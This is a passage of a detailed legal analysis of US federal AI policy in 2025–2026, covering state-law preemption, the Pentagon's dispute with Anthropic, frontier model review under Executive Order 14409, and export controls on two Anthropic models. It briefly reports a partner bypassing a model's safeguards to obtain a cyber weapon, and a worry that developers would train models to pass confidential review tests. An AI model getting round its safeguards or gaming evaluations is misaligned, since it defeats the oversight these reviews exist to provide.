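| Sue states over their AI laws | A new Justice Department task force | The Commerce Clause, existing federal regulations, or any other ground the attorney general finds |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | The president's power to direct the department |
| Withhold certain broadband funds | Commerce Department | The 2021 statute behind the broadband program |
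| Withhold other discretionary grants | All agencies | The statute behind each grant |
| Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | FCC | None stated, but probably the Communications Act |
| Issue a policy statement against state laws that require altered outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices |

The list of onerous state laws faces few legal obstacles because it has no legal effect of its own. It matters because other agencies use it to choose which states to sue or deny funding.

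**Lawsuits.** Courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that some state AI laws violate it by burdening the national market for little local benefit. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the doctrine chiefly targets laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. State AI laws generally treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike.

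Supporters of the lawsuits prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case under which a court can strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock replied that a judge would then have to decide that New York's AI safety law, for example, does not make anyone safer, and judges usually leave such questions to legislatures. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, in the conservative Daily Signal, raised similar doubts about the theory. The lawsuits could also rely on existing federal regulations, but few of these address AI, and companies could already have sued on that ground themselves.

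Congress created a $42.45 billion program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. According to Bullock, more than $21 billion of it will probably not be spent on building networks, and Trump's order puts this portion at risk for states with onerous AI laws. The main objection is that Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not let Commerce withhold it over an unrelated policy. Trump asserts in the order that inconsistent AI laws threaten broadband deployment, but Bullock found that connection hard to take seriously.

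States have won cases with similar arguments. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. A year later, a federal judge there permanently barred comparable conditions on public safety grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*.

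But the broadband statute gives the government a stronger defense. It exempts the program from the usual rule against arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, courts can overturn decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that their claim falls outside that limit. Even if they eventually won, a delay of several years could deter a poor rural state from passing an AI law, while California can more easily do without the money. Bullock therefore considered the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation.

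**Other grants.** Federal agencies give states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Some programs' statutes give the agency almost complete discretion, but for most grants Bullock expected the same objection to unrelated conditions to succeed.

The FCC's authority under the Communications Act covers telecommunications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. The major questions doctrine makes it harder still for the commission to claim authority over a new industry under an old statute. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who nonetheless called the attempt a "Quixotic exercise in futility". Bullock knew of no FCC power equivalent to the one in the Defense Production Act that Biden used for his reporting rules.

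An FTC policy statement cannot ordinarily preempt state law by itself, so the commission would need a later regulation or a court to adopt its reasoning. The preemption theory is that a law like Colorado's makes companies deceive consumers by changing truthful outputs. Bullock dislikes the Colorado law but found nothing in it that requires a false answer, since it covers only discrimination that is already unlawful. He also found no earlier case of the commission using its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

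The final order was milder than a draft that leaked in November. Trump removed passages that criticized California's law on frontier AI transparency and dismissed catastrophic risk as "purely speculative", and he added a promise to protect state child safety laws. That promise covers only the proposal his advisers were to write for Congress, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

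### The March 2026 framework, Congress and the courts

The proposal for Congress has the firmest legal basis because Congress would enact it as a statute. The administration announced its National Policy Framework for AI on 20 March 2026. White House officials wanted Congress to act within the year, according to the *Scaling Laws* episode *Trump's New AI Framework with Helen Toner & Dean Ball* (Frazier, Toner and Ball, 2026). The December order required the recommended legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state purchasing of AI.

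In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group called the draft's protections too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

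Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In exchange for preemption, the Senate draft would thus create a federal power that the administration had avoided claiming for itself: Trump's June 2026 order on model review had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

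The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. In August the department backed Elon Musk's company xAI in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic intimate images. xAI relied on the First Amendment, so the case did not test the December order's preemption theories. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

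Congress had not enacted a national standard by the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. In Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the new Congress could still pass a federal standard and toughen oversight.

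## Compulsion, export controls and model review in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Hegseth warned that if Amodei refused, the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company supply its technology on those terms. Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to both limits, but in January Hegseth ordered the department to adopt "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days.

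Hegseth was threatening to use the Defense Production Act to dictate what an AI developer sold, a much broader assertion of authority than Biden's use of the Act to get information from developers.

### What Title I could compel

The next day, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out how far the act would support him. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its court fight with the Pentagon, as the list of counsel in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows, and he now works for the company. The February article is not especially favorable to Anthropic's legal position, though.

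He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, the compulsory part of the act. Title I's best-established power puts government orders first in the queue, but that would not have helped because the Pentagon's complaint was not about delays. Hegseth needed the power either to make a company accept a contract or to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Both powers are largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

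The Pentagon could have demanded the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions. For each demand, Rozenshtein asks whether the act can compel a company to supply a product it does not make, and whether Claude on the Pentagon's terms would be such a product. If the act can compel this, the government has the stronger statutory argument on both demands. If it cannot, the outcome depends on what counts as a new product.

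The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the act covers products a company does not make. Baker replies that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly but did not. A Commerce Department regulation also lets companies reject a priority order for an item they do not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

The major questions doctrine supports Baker's reading. Days earlier the Supreme Court had struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that only three justices joined the passage that found no exception to the doctrine for national security statutes. The government's answer is that Congress wrote the DPA so that presidents could direct private industry. Rozenshtein accepts this argument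 for demands close to priority access but thinks it weakens as the demands become more unusual.

The government would argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product, because only the terms of sale change, not the model's weights or abilities. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a Claude without them. It could also point to a rule that lets companies refuse buyers who will not meet their "regularly established terms of sale", although Commerce can set that rule aside. Charlie Bullock said neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

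Anthropic's position is much stronger if the government demands a retrained Claude, because a model with different training looks like a different product. The government has a textual argument, since the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept it. Forced retraining would also raise the First Amendment question of whether a developer's training choices are expression, which no court has settled.

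The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural statute that contains no power to compel production. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority Congress had chosen not to give. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the DPA contains a power to compel production. Rozenshtein concluded from the Apple cases that judges may still balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

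Because defying a DPA order is a crime, he expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for an immediate restraining order. But he thought a credible threat might be enough, without Hegseth having to win in court. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write the rules for military AI. He argued that if statutes had limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen. This seems a little optimistic, because Congress might well have permitted something Anthropic refuses to do, and the same dispute would then have arisen under a clearer statute.

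On 27 February Hegseth dropped the DPA threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted would not survive in court. Their prediction has been half right so far. District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

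### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by early May the press was reporting that the White House planned to vet frontier models before release. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make such vetting mandatory. Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI. He and Frazier had proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" arrangement that would use the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

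The order that Trump signed on 2 June is consistent with that legal advice, whether or not he drew on it. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), he relies on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute. Section 3 sets up the review in two parts.

First, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

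Agencies also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before the partners get the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. Many press accounts wrongly described this as a 30-day review before public release.

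Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The same Just Security article doubts that this conceded much, since courts would quickly have blocked a permit system with no statute behind it. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. An agency whose own statute lets it restrict a model could therefore do so without violating the order.

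Developers have less choice over whether a model is designated as covered than over whether the government gets access to it. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Lawfare's most detailed analysis of the order, points out that the NSA director doesn't have to wait for a developer's request before designating a model. According to her account, the White House planned a signing ceremony in May but canceled it hours beforehand after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some of the objectors worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The signed version cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

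Tillipman thinks it could do so through federal purchasing, without anybody issuing a license. Congress could require agencies to buy only reviewed models. The White House could write the review into procurement rules. Or a single contracting officer could give extra credit to bidders with reviewed models, and a later officer could make review a minimum condition. She has a good precedent in FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, which began as budget office guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and ended up in a statute. Companies that sell nothing to the government could also face pressure, because federal contractors pass their obligations down to their suppliers.

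Her closest AI example is the "woke AI" order. The Energy Department has already made compliance with that order's principles a condition of contract awards and payment, and its clause applies to subcontractors at every level. This shows that the purchasing route works quickly, but not that any agency has used it for frontier model review. In June, the framework agencies would use for that did not exist yet.

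Tillipman objects most to the secrecy. CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, under publicly announced agreements with developers. Trump's order instead gave the decisive judgment to the NSA, which applies a threshold that outsiders cannot see, and it provided no right of appeal. She accepts that the test questions must stay confidential because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes that CAISI publish the standard and that the NSA supply the classified threat information in an annex.

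Unlike Tillipman, some critics wanted review to be mandatory. A Just Security article of 5 June argues that the order's main flaw is that review is optional, because a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound."

### The "is informed" letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The models returned on 1 July.

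Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license for a specified item or activity. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Three days later Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order, unlike the supply chain designation. Commerce had not published the letter, so he had to consider what it might be controlling:

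- **The model's weights.** These are the easiest to treat as an export, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model online. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack arguably qualify.
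- **Any use of the running model.** This is the hardest to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

A complete ban on foreign users therefore needed a further argument, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous outputs from them. The two sides disagreed about the facts. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein did not try to decide between the two accounts, but he noted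 that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth had celebrated the order.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the day after his article. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* could therefore compare the order with the provisions Commerce had cited, and found that they fit it poorly. One provision concerns military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce had barred foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology.

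The essay's main objection is that giving somebody access to a model does not export it. Inside the United States, an export to a foreign national requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or code.

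Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model by distillation, training their own system on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. The essay compares distillation to working backward from a program's machine-readable version to its source code. Programmers can do this with difficulty, but the rules on release to foreign nationals still exclude the machine-readable version. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

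The essay also rejects Rozenshtein's theory about outputs. Commerce's letter named the two models but did not identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. This omission is a serious problem for the theory and makes the "plausible" case weaker than it seemed on 15 June. The ban on foreign employees who handle the weights probably has the best chance in court, since the essay agrees that access to weights is likely a release. That would not have justified cutting off ordinary users.

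Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* focused more on Commerce's method than on definitions. Commerce often sends such letters about particular customers, and they often come before broader public rules. But a private order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. It also left other developers unsure whether their models had the same weakness and might be treated the same way. The article urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to address it. Rozenshtein similarly called on Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

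The start-up Legion LegalTech sued the government in late June, and Anderson and colleagues discussed its statutory and constitutional claims on *Rational Security*. Both models were available again about a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

### Whether the review is a license in practice

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. The June order had based its test on cyber capabilities alone and had not distinguished closed models from open ones.

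Adam Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order leaves the last question open because Trump never defined a "trusted partner". In August, De Mooy (2026) had pressed the administration for answers about the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

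Conner had set out his evidence that month in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that after the June letter, every developer knew what the government could do to a company that refused a request. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concludes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when it can be released to the public.

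A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also supports him. In it, two people familiar with the matter said officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

The system is arguably still voluntary, because no statute requires a developer to take part and the order sets no penalty for refusing. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of the framework as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", although a source in the article says it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

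Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI, which had told Politico that it wanted mandatory evaluations, agreed within days of the June order to give the government early access. The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" argues that leading developers gain from a system that makes them official partners and keeps smaller rivals out. So Conner cannot treat all of OpenAI's cooperation as a response to what happened to Anthropic. But agreeing to 30 days of government testing is different from holding back a finished product it had planned to launch openly, and Altman was plainly unhappy about the delay.

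The description "de facto licensing" seems fair for the summer of 2026, at least for closed models from the largest American developers. The government asked for a limited release, got it, and reportedly decided when it should end. It is less certain that the arrangement will last, because the main threat behind it is an export power that the government has used against a model only once, on a doubtful reading of the rules. If a developer went to court, the government might not be able to enforce its request.

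Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. He concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could use secret discretion to favor allies. He imagines one party's national committee getting a new model before an election while the other does not. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

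### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In an executive order the same day, he told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI. Arnold & Porter explained in November that the new name did not change AI's legal definition.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These promises go further into how a company runs itself than the June framework does, but breaking one is not in itself a violation of a statute.
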